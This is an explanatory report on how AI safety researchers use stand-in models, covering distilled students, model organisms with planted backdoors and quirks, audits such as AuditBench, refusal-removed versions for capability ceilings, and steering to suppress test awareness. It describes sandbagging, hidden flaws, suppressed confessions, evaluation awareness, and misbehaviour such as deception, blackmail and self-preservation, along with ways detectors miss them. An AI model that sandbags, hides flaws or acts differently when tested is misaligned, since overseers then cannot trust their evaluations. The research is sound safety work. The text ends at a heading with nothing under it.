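### From teacher to student, and from student to teacher

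A large model's safe refusal rate does not show that a small model that learned from it will have a safe rate too. Healing Qwen2.5-1.5B on replies from the same teacher, R1, produced very different refusal rates depending on which replies the data included, so R1's own rate predicts little about a student's. A student's poor rate also does not show that its teacher is unsafe, because the teacher may have received safety training that the student did not.

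Evidence from a teacher model is strongest when used to set an upper limit on what its student can do. If a capable teacher could not complete a dangerous task with its refusals removed, a much smaller student probably can't either. But the student may have specialized knowledge from its own pretraining, and a later developer may have added more. If the teacher failed only because it refused, its failure sets no upper limit, and a student that refuses less could give users more dangerous help than the teacher does. A student's failure sets no limit on what a larger teacher can do, but its success is some evidence that the teacher can do the task too, unless the skill came from the student's own base model.

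Showing that a behavior is possible takes less evidence than showing what caused it. If a student model trained on a reasoning model's output deceives, then models made this way can deceive, even if researchers built the student as a model organism. Attributing the deception to the teacher requires a control, such as another student with the same base model and a different teacher. If both students deceive, the teacher is probably not the cause.

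A **mechanism** found in one model has to be searched for again in the other, because teacher and student usually have different numbers of layers and units. Researchers often study R1's students because R1 itself is too large for many laboratories to examine. Three of the four models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* are distilled, and none of those three received R1's safety training, so how they refuse may not resemble the mechanism that this training produced in R1. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is a useful contrast because it is also small enough to study but had its own explicit safety training.

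Whether a method transfers depends on what it takes as input. A classifier trained on R1's activations cannot run on a student whose activation vectors have a different length. A researcher can train a new classifier by the same recipe, but the pruned Llama models show that a recipe can work less well even when half the original weights remain. A detector that takes only the text of replies as input will run on both models, but the tester has to measure its error rates again on the student's replies, because the student may write shorter reasoning or make different mistakes.

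## Models fine-tuned to have a known flaw

Model organisms are models with a deliberately planted flaw. Safety researchers often argue that a detector that finds planted flaws would also find natural ones. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this argument by examining what the detectors pick up and by planting the same flaw in several ways. A tool that easily found a flaw in one organism often missed the same flaw in another.

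Well-known early examples of these models, called model organisms, come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoors persisted through safety training, which showed that such training can fail to remove them. If a model organism is used to rate a detector, its flaw must also resemble a natural one in whatever the detector picks up.

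### How an adapter changes a model

Many organisms are made with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a fixed number that sets how strong the change is. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, A and B together have about 524,000 entries, or about 3 percent as many.

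The adapter's matrix A condenses the layer's input into r numbers, and matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the output. For any input, this change is limited to combinations of the same r directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. A flaw that arises during full training does not have this limit. Researchers can weaken the adapter's flaw by lowering the scaling factor α, and can combine the effects of two adapters by adding them together.

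### What researchers train the organism on

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two common kinds of training data. *Demonstration transcripts* are conversations in which the assistant shows the flaw. For each flaw, they used 3,000 of these and 3,000 ordinary conversations. *Synthetic documents* only describe the flaw. They generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the flaw. After training on these, a model told that it was PRISM-4 behaved as the documents described.

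Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one with the flaw and one without. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, its loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( q(y⁺|x) / q₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( q(y⁻|x) / q₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here q is the probability under the model in training, and q₀ is the probability under a copy frozen at the start of training. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the flawed reply becomes more likely relative to the sound one. Words the two replies share before they first diverge contribute equally to both ratios and cancel out, so they do not affect the loss. Training on transcripts, by contrast, pushes the model to imitate every word of the reply, including its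 style and layout.

### AuditBench

In an *auditing game*, people investigate a model and try to identify its flaw without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator.

Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 main model organisms by training rank-64 adapters on Llama 3.3 70B. Each organism has one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The organisms often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter to stop them. They trained half the organisms to imitate replies with the confessions removed. For the other half they used KTO, a preference method that also penalized the original confessions. Each behaviour has four organisms because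 the researchers used two ways to plant it and two ways to suppress confessions.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the organism and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of document-trained organisms with the imitation method, but in 22.2 percent of investigations of transcript-trained organisms with KTO.

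The most successful tool made the organism continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant. It raised the success rate to 86.6 percent on the easiest type of organism, but on the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The tool probably worked largely because of the training recipe, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw is likely to write more of them when given text to continue. Another tool had the organism write the user's next message. When this tool was used on an organism that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, the organism wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. Both tools recovered traces of the organisms' training data, which was almost entirely about the flaw or included thousands of examples of it.

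Even the ranking of tools depended on how the organisms were trained. Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest organisms but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on those trained with KTO. A developer who tested tools on only one type of organism could choose one that makes audits of another type less successful.

These success rates also don't measure false alarms. An investigation with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. False alarms are a real risk. When one tool shifted the organisms' activations towards honesty, they often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. This sent the agent after false leads, and it succeeded 22.3 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent with plain chat.

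### Traces that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a planted flaw can leave clear traces inside the network. They studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give dangerous advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a game, and one, from the subliminal learning experiments, had learned a preference for cats.

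Their method compares the organism with the model it came from:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the organism's and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate each average into words. The *logit lens* does this by feeding an activation straight into the model's output layer, to see which tokens it favours. A related method, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out.
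4. Add a multiple of the average to the organism's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the replies.

Averaging is what makes this work. Suppose the difference on text i is a constant shift c plus a part eᵢ that depends on the text. The average over N texts is then:

average difference = c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

If the text-specific parts are unrelated and centred on zero, averaging N texts shrinks them by a factor of about the square root of N, or about a hundredfold for 10,000 texts. This leaves the shift that fine-tuning added to every text, whether or not the text was relevant. In an organism with false beliefs about baking, this shift translated into words such as "culinary". When the shift was amplified, the same organism responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cake. At the best position for each model, between 20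 and 80 percent of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the training data.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models a few questions. Another model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the description identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more meant it also identified specific details.

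| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that asked no questions did twice as well as one that asked 50. For an auditor, this is weaker evidence in favor of methods that examine activations than it seems. The text in step 1 was unrelated to the flaw, so the agent was largely detecting a trace that training had left in the activations regardless of the text.

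The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always being somewhat biased toward baking. To test this, the researchers took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. The fine-tuned model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it also became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much overall that replacing its activations in almost any direction made it perform worse.

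Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well when five of the false-fact organisms were compared with a base model that had not yet had chat training, so the narrow training stood out over the much broader earlier training. A flaw that developed during broad post-training would probably not stand out in this way, so the 91 percent is weak evidence of the chance of finding one.

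### One flaw planted seven ways

AuditBench did not match how strongly its organisms showed each behaviour, so some of the difference between its recipes could come from flaws that were more visible. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: a set of false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

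Six of the seven training methods used by Szablewski and colleagues started from a finished model and trained it on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated training*, added the quirk during the model's original post-training. OLMo's developers publish their data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its whole preference-training stage with quirk examples making up less than 2.5 percent of about 378,000 pairs. The result approximates a model that picked up a flaw from a small fault in its training data. They trained all the weights in every method instead of using LoRA adapters, so adapters cannot explain their results.

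They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the methods produced each quirk about equally often. In the OLMo organisms, the rates averaged about 28 percent for baking, 12 percent for Italian food and 77 percent for submarines, and nearly all the variants were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. They also trained 96 student models on replies from these organisms or from models prompted to show the quirk. The teacher and student always had different base models, to rule out subliminal learning.

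Researchers then tested whether four tools could reveal the quirks from activations on unrelated text. The widest comparison used *activation oracles*, models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.

| Organism | Quirk identified with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference training | 10.8% |
| Students of trained organisms, average | 16.3% |
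| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Integrated organisms were the hardest or second hardest to read in essentially every comparison using activation oracles or steering, which adds the activation difference while the model writes. The logit lens gave one clear exception, on Italian food. Otherwise, the ranking of methods varied by quirk and between the two base models. Among submarine organisms of the same strength, those trained on fully synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on rewritten existing data. Chance in training mattered less, since shuffling the order of the data hardly changed the scores, although this could be checked only for baking.

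A clean audit is weaker evidence that a model is sound when activation oracles catch 10.8 percent of flawed models rather than 41.1 percent. Suppose they raise a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. At the 41.1 percent detection rate, finding nothing multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 0.95 / 0.589, or about 1.6. At 10.8 percent, the factor is 0.95 / 0.892, or about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. A positive finding keeps more of its evidential value at the lower detection rate, provided that someone has measured the false alarm rate on sound models like the one under audit.

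All these figures come from comparisons with the model before it was given the quirk. Without that earlier model, the tools often did poorly. An outside auditor of a commercial model would usually not have one, and a developer may have no version known to be free of the flaw. The study's models are very small by current standards and its quirks are harmless, so more complex flaws in larger models could be easier or harder to detect. Integrated training also covered only one stage of post-training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

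### Damage that comes with the flaw

Fine-tuning for a single behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured this in model organisms that other researchers had released. They took 80 from the Pando collection, all versions of Gemma 2 2B with adapters. Each had been trained to give a one-word answer on whether to buy a car, following a hidden rule.

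Wang and colleagues compared each organism with its base model on chat quality and on how natural its reasoning looked. An AI judge scored the organism's chat replies on a standard test. To measure naturalness, the judge read worked mathematics answers and guessed whether the organism or the base model had written them. A naturalness score of 100 percent means the judge could not tell the two apart. The released organisms averaged 85.7 percent of the base model's chat quality but only 46.7 percent for naturalness. One organism gave no reason when asked to explain a decision.

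They then retrained all 80 models on the same rules with preference pairs. General knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of reasoning all improved significantly. Much of the damage had therefore come from the training method rather than the hidden rules.

The repair also changed how well one interpretability tool, the logit lens, worked. They tried nine tools on both sets and checked whether each tool's accuracy rose most in the organisms that had recovered most. This was true of the logit lens, and the recovery scores accounted for an additional 25 percent of the variation in its improvement. They found a similar pattern in 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had built, where the logit lens did better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58).

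These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues did not vary damage while holding everything else fixed. Their new organisms show that the pattern is not universal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, detected more of the bias in organisms that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For a gender bias, it detected less in organisms with better chat quality (−0.40).

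### Too easy for one tool, too hard for another

Narrow training can make a detector's score too high or too low. It can add traces of the flaw's subject to every activation, which helps a tool that compares the fine-tuned model with the original. It can also leave the model unable to explain itself or converse normally, which removes evidence that other tools need. The two effects don't cancel predictably, because each tool relies on different evidence.

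Comparisons on damaged organisms would exaggerate the advantage of examining activations over questioning the model. An auditor who asks a Pando organism for its reasons gets nothing, while a tool that reads activations may still find useful information. In the medical organisms, success by chat alone closely followed how often the organism mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so an auditor questioning an organism that cannot reason in writing loses the main clue.

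The logit lens result is harder to explain. General damage may add its own large changes to the activations, such as a tendency to repeat words, and these may keep tokens related to the flaw off the lens's short list. This would fit the correlations in both older collections, but nobody has tested it directly.

Damage probably does not explain why integrated organisms are hard to read. In the reanalysis by Wang and colleagues, organisms from preference training had kept more of their abilities than those trained on transcripts or documents. This is less certain for the students, which learned from transcripts, a method that can do damage. But all the students were trained this way, and those with preference-trained teachers were still about five times harder to read than those with transcript-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on transcripts or documents leaves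 an unnatural style in an organism, and that a student avoids this style by learning from a teacher's ordinary replies.

If a tool misses an obvious flaw planted in a model organism whose general abilities are intact, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle natural flaw. If fine-tuning badly damaged the organism, however, the damage may have caused the miss. Testers therefore need to measure the organism's general abilities to interpret a miss.

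### What organisms can show

Organisms are still useful because the researcher knows what was planted and can score an auditor's report against it. With a natural flaw, an auditor who reports something unexpected may be wrong or may have found a second flaw, and it can be hard to tell which. The original model also serves as a control without the planted flaw, and researchers can repeat a test as often as they like while changing one factor at a time. They needed this kind of control to discover that training methods matter so much.

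Model organisms can also show that a flaw could arise by accident. In *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers plant the narrow fault, but the broad misbehaviour develops without any examples of it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three such organisms by training rank-32 adapters for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. On questions outside those subjects, 27 to 35 percent of their replies were coherent and misaligned. A company could plausibly fine-tune a model on bad advice without realizing it, so these organisms are better evidence that a flaw could arise by accident than one that learned its flaw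 from 40,000 invented reports.

Haseeb and Tahir also looked for a shared mechanism. They ranked the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three organisms. They replaced the output of each organism's top five heads with the original model's and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

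| Misaligned replies | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The intervention is the right kind of evidence for a claim about mechanism, and it did not reduce coherence. But the test used only nine prompts, and the three model organisms share a base model and almost the same training recipe. The heads may be where this base model tends to store misalignment, or where training this kind of adapter tends to produce it.

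### Repairs and their costs

**Mixing in unrelated data** is the easiest repair. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents used to plant a false fact. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. However, the mixing also weakened the implanted belief in Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without removing the flaw.

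Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm the benefit of mixing in other training data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made two organisms much harder to read and two much easier, and made little difference to the other four. They had kept the strength of the flaw constant, so part of the earlier benefit may have arisen because mixing weakened the flaw. Their mixing data also contained many duplicates, which may have reduced its effect. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After mixing with one data set, 11.1 percent of the organisms' reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the base model. Mixing had almost no readable traces to remove in these organisms, perhaps because they had learned only which answer to choose.

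Integrated training most closely imitates how a flaw might arise in practice, but it requires the original training data and a full training stage. Training the baking quirk into OLMo this way took about 378,000 examples, compared with about 2,700 for ordinary preference training on the finished model. Distilling from a preference-trained organism produced models at least as hard to read, with far less computing. But a distilled model imitates a natural flaw less directly, because it learned the flaw entirely from another model's replies.

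**Merging back towards the base model** takes a weighted average of the weights before and after fine-tuning. For a LoRA organism with weight q on the fine-tuned version, the average simplifies:

(1 − q) × W + q × (W + (α / r) × BA) = W + q × (α / r) × BA

Merging is therefore the same as lowering α. Wang and colleagues merged a model organism that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, it showed the bias about as often as before merging, but its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the base model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias fell below the level they required. Merged organisms had the best combined scores for all three medical biases.

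The score is higher for models closer to the base model, but a model with a natural flaw need not be close to any sound model. Turning down the adapter also reduces any trace it leaves, so a merged organism may be a harder test for reasons unrelated to realism. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could optimize for these measures without making an organism more realistic.

### Flaws that nobody planted

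A direct test would run the same detectors on planted flaws and on a flaw that arose by accident in a production model, and compare how often they succeed. None of the five studies did this. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely, and that no one knows which training recipe best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

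AuditBench could help test how well auditing tools find quirks that nobody planted. The Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned already had quirks of its own, and they did not remove them. An agent that reports one of these gets no credit, because only the planted behaviour counts towards the score. Researchers could confirm the original quirks with separate behavioural tests and then check how often each tool finds them.

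Even that comparison would favour the detectors, since it can only use natural flaws that someone has already noticed. A detector that finds all of them could still miss the kind that every earlier test has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem with organisms by planting a flaw that no existing tool finds. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms from many recipes, including the distilled and integrated ones, and matching and reporting the strength of the flaw. When an audit finds nothing, the lowest detection rate across those recipes is a more cautious basis than the average for judging the result, though a natural flaw could be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

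## Versions altered so that a test can be run

Researchers build model organisms by adding a flaw, but they make other stand-ins by removing something that would block a measurement. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers train them away or train the model to perform a dangerous task, as an attacker might. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it, so developers alter the model's activations while it runs.

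### The ceiling argument

Anthropic describes the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview as one without any safeguards, and used it in tests for catastrophic risks. Most of the company's tests of this kind are what Anthropic calls *rule-out evaluations*. A low score is meant to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score only means that the test can no longer establish this. The argument for testing a helpful-only version has two premises:

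1. The helpful-only version is at least as capable of the task as the shipped model.
2. The testers got close to the best performance that this version can give. Testers call this adequate *elicitation*.

If both are true, the shipped model can do little or no better than the measured score. Let s be that score, S the best score the helpful-only version could reach with ideal prompts and tools, and D the best score the shipped model could reach. Then:

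D − s = (D − S) + (S − s)

The first premise makes the first bracket zero or negative, and the second premise makes the second bracket small. Suppose the danger threshold is 50 and the helpful-only version scores 40. If removing the refusals lowered that score by 4 points, and better tools would have raised it by 8, the shipped model could score 52.

How much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed depends on the method. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. With mild tuning of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model's score on the science benchmark GPQA held up. Cruder methods, such as deleting weights, as Wei and colleagues did, can do more damage.

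GPQA is also a rather general check, because a model could lose some skill at troubleshooting laboratory work and still keep its GPQA score. A closer check would run both versions on harmless tasks from the dangerous field, which neither version refuses. Most of the biology tests Wallace and colleagues used are of this type.

Further training can also make the first premise false, if the main model gains abilities after the developer has split off the helpful-only version. Anthropic tested several safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. Some did better on biological and other weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score from any snapshot. This is a sensible precaution, but if the release candidate gained a dangerous skill after the last helpful-only snapshot, its refusals could still hide the gain.

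The second premise is harder to defend, because nobody knows what better prompts or tools would have achieved. An experimental *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one AI research task compared with Anthropic's standard scaffold. Another test measured whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to escape detection. Anthropic judged that it had elicited Opus 4.6's abilities so poorly on this test that it had little confidence in the result.

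Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of experts worked on biology scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's abilities. The low scores therefore apply to Mythos 5.2 with those tools, and a team with better tools might have done better.

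### Underperformance on purpose

A model might also *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Helpful-only training removes ordinary refusals, but it is not guaranteed to remove sandbagging.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 in two ways, the first of which was to review transcripts. The company drew 1,000 at random from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, or signs that the model had considered either. A researcher read the grader's responses for every transcript with a nonzero sandbagging score or a raised score for anything else concerning, and found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts puts the rate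 below about 0.3 percent, if the grader would have caught every case.

The second check could detect sandbagging that the model never put into words. If a model starts to sandbag partway through training, its score on some task should fall. Anthropic compared successive snapshots on about 200 tasks and flagged a task if a fairly poor score from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) was higher than a fairly good score from a later one (the 70th percentile). Eight tasks were flagged.

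| Tasks flagged | Subject | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI research | Scores near the maximum, on tasks prone to cheating |
| 3 | Weapons-related | Later safety-trained snapshots refused, while the helpful-only one scored highly |
| 1 | Cybersecurity | A quirk in short contexts, absent in longer ones |
| 2 | Weapons-related | No clear cause, probably harmless variation |

The three tasks with refusals show why developers need helpful-only models, since the safety-trained snapshots alone would have made the ability look weaker than it was. Only the last two matter for sandbagging. Anthropic did not find them concerning, but it described its investigation as cursory.

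The method would also miss a model that held back from the first snapshot onwards, because its score would not fall. It might miss a model that began to hold back later, if growth in the model's real ability kept the score level. Anthropic acknowledges that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down the intention, but that assumption would need new evidence for each new model.

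### Ability and willingness

The chance that a model causes harm in response to one request is roughly a product:

chance of harm = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Helpful-only training makes a model try almost every time it is asked to do something harmful, so the test measures how often it succeeds when it tries. The shipped model may try much less often, but if it is no more capable, the helpful-only version's success rate is still an upper bound on its chance of causing harm.

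A tendency cannot transfer in the same way, because the developer deliberately changed the first factor, the tendency to comply. On a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scores zero because it always refuses. After training to remove refusals and improve its biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent, so neither score can be used to estimate the other. For the same reason, Anthropic reported separate influence-campaign test results for the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 and the fully trained model, which continued to refuse.

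A test can't measure a model's capability if the model refuses to answer. The GPT-6.2 Astra variant that refused every request in SecureBio's screening test might have done well or badly if it had answered.

Other tendencies, such as lying or sabotage, are even less predictable. Helpful-only training rewards compliance with harmful requests, and its effects may spread to unrelated behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. These changes may not all go in the same direction. For example, a helpful-only model that follows instructions more faithfully could sabotage its user's work less often than the product does. A developer therefore cannot assume that the helpful-only version's rate of lying or sabotage is an upper limit on the product's.

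The ceiling also applies only to a single attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 2 percent per attempt, 100 attempts give an 87 percent chance. Someone searching public code for security holes can make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system may be caught long before the hundredth.

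### Fine-tuning in place of an attacker

Developers who test a helpful-only version of a closed model assume that an attacker can get past all the refusals but cannot retrain the model. The second assumption fails for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would not use that version, and before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to build the version that such an attacker would use.

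In "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do extensive further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They started from a near-final snapshot of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, and continued reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own training software. They first trained away the model's refusals, then made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

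The biology version was trained to use a web browser while reasoning. Its training data were public and internal biology questions, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for it to find. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak system. It had a terminal, security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

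OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as enough help for a novice to create a known biological threat. It had judged o3 below that level, so it used o3 as a reference point. The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on the other internal benchmarks. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

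Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time, according to a classifier. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Three other ways of improving the model's performance added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge.

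According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because it concerns the kind of derivative that makes an open release dangerous. It has limits as an upper bound, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no previously unknown real-world software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. An attacker might also restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, though Wallace and colleagues have some evidence that this would not bring an easy gain. OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without the same reduction in biology data, did no better on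 the biology tests after they removed its refusals too.

The comparison with rival open models supports a different claim, that the release added little to what attackers already had. On most biology tests, some existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become and overestimated what gpt-oss added. This makes their estimate cautious for a single release. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach the High level without any one of them looking like a large step.

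The ceiling on a model's skill also reflects only the elicitation methods available when the tests took place. If someone later finds a better method, a company can withdraw a closed model, but copies of open weights stay in circulation, and attackers can apply the new method to them.

### Steering a model away from suspicion

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it does not stop the model from detecting a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. One response is to suppress this awareness by steering the model and see whether its behaviour changes. The steered model has the same weights as the deployed model but altered activations.

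For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its steering vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might describe an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other an AI having a conversation with a user. The difference between the activations they produce is a direction associated with being tested:

v = activations(test prompt) − activations(ordinary prompt)

steered activations = activations − 0.1 × v

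Anthropic scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations in the middle layer. The output began to degenerate above a strength of roughly 0.1.

It tried four vectors of this kind in its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI auditor puts the model through many simulated situations. The vector from the pair above had the largest effect. Opus 4.6 was less likely to mention that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. This rate was higher than the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperation with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted to misuse the model. Unprompted deception and self-preservation or power-seeking increased by less.

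Any change to the activations might disturb behaviour, much as random changes to weights sometimes moved refusal rates in Kaya's experiments. Anthropic therefore also steered with control vectors from pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had substantially smaller effects. The relevant comparison is between the test vector and the controls. If misbehaviour is 4 percent without steering, 5 percent with a control vector and 9 percent with the test vector, then about 4 points of the 5-point rise are specific to the test vector, and the other point would come from any change of that size.

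The controls rule out general disturbance, but they don't establish that the vector represents only awareness of tests. The other three evaluation vectors had much smaller effects, perhaps because they captured awareness less well. The effective vector may also represent a general suspicion of the user, since its test prompt mentioned a simulated conversation. An earlier experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, has a similar ambiguity. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training. Suppressing one for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But suppressing a feature that alignment training strengthened could also undo part of that training.

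On other tests, Opus 4.6's rate of misbehavior stayed near zero under steering. These tests covered blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and helping to deceive users. Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by suppressing test awareness and refusal during a biology benchmark, and accuracy did not change significantly.

These null results would be more reassuring if steering had removed the awareness completely. To check, Anthropic applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail test and counted a reply as aware if any reading mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced hidden awareness, but the hidden rate stayed fairly high. That rate is hard to interpret because, under this counting rule, independent false mentions on just 2 percent of tokens would mark about 64 percent of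 replies as aware even if none were. The drop in the rate is better evidence than its level, and it suggests that the steered model was still partly aware.

### What a steered model stands for

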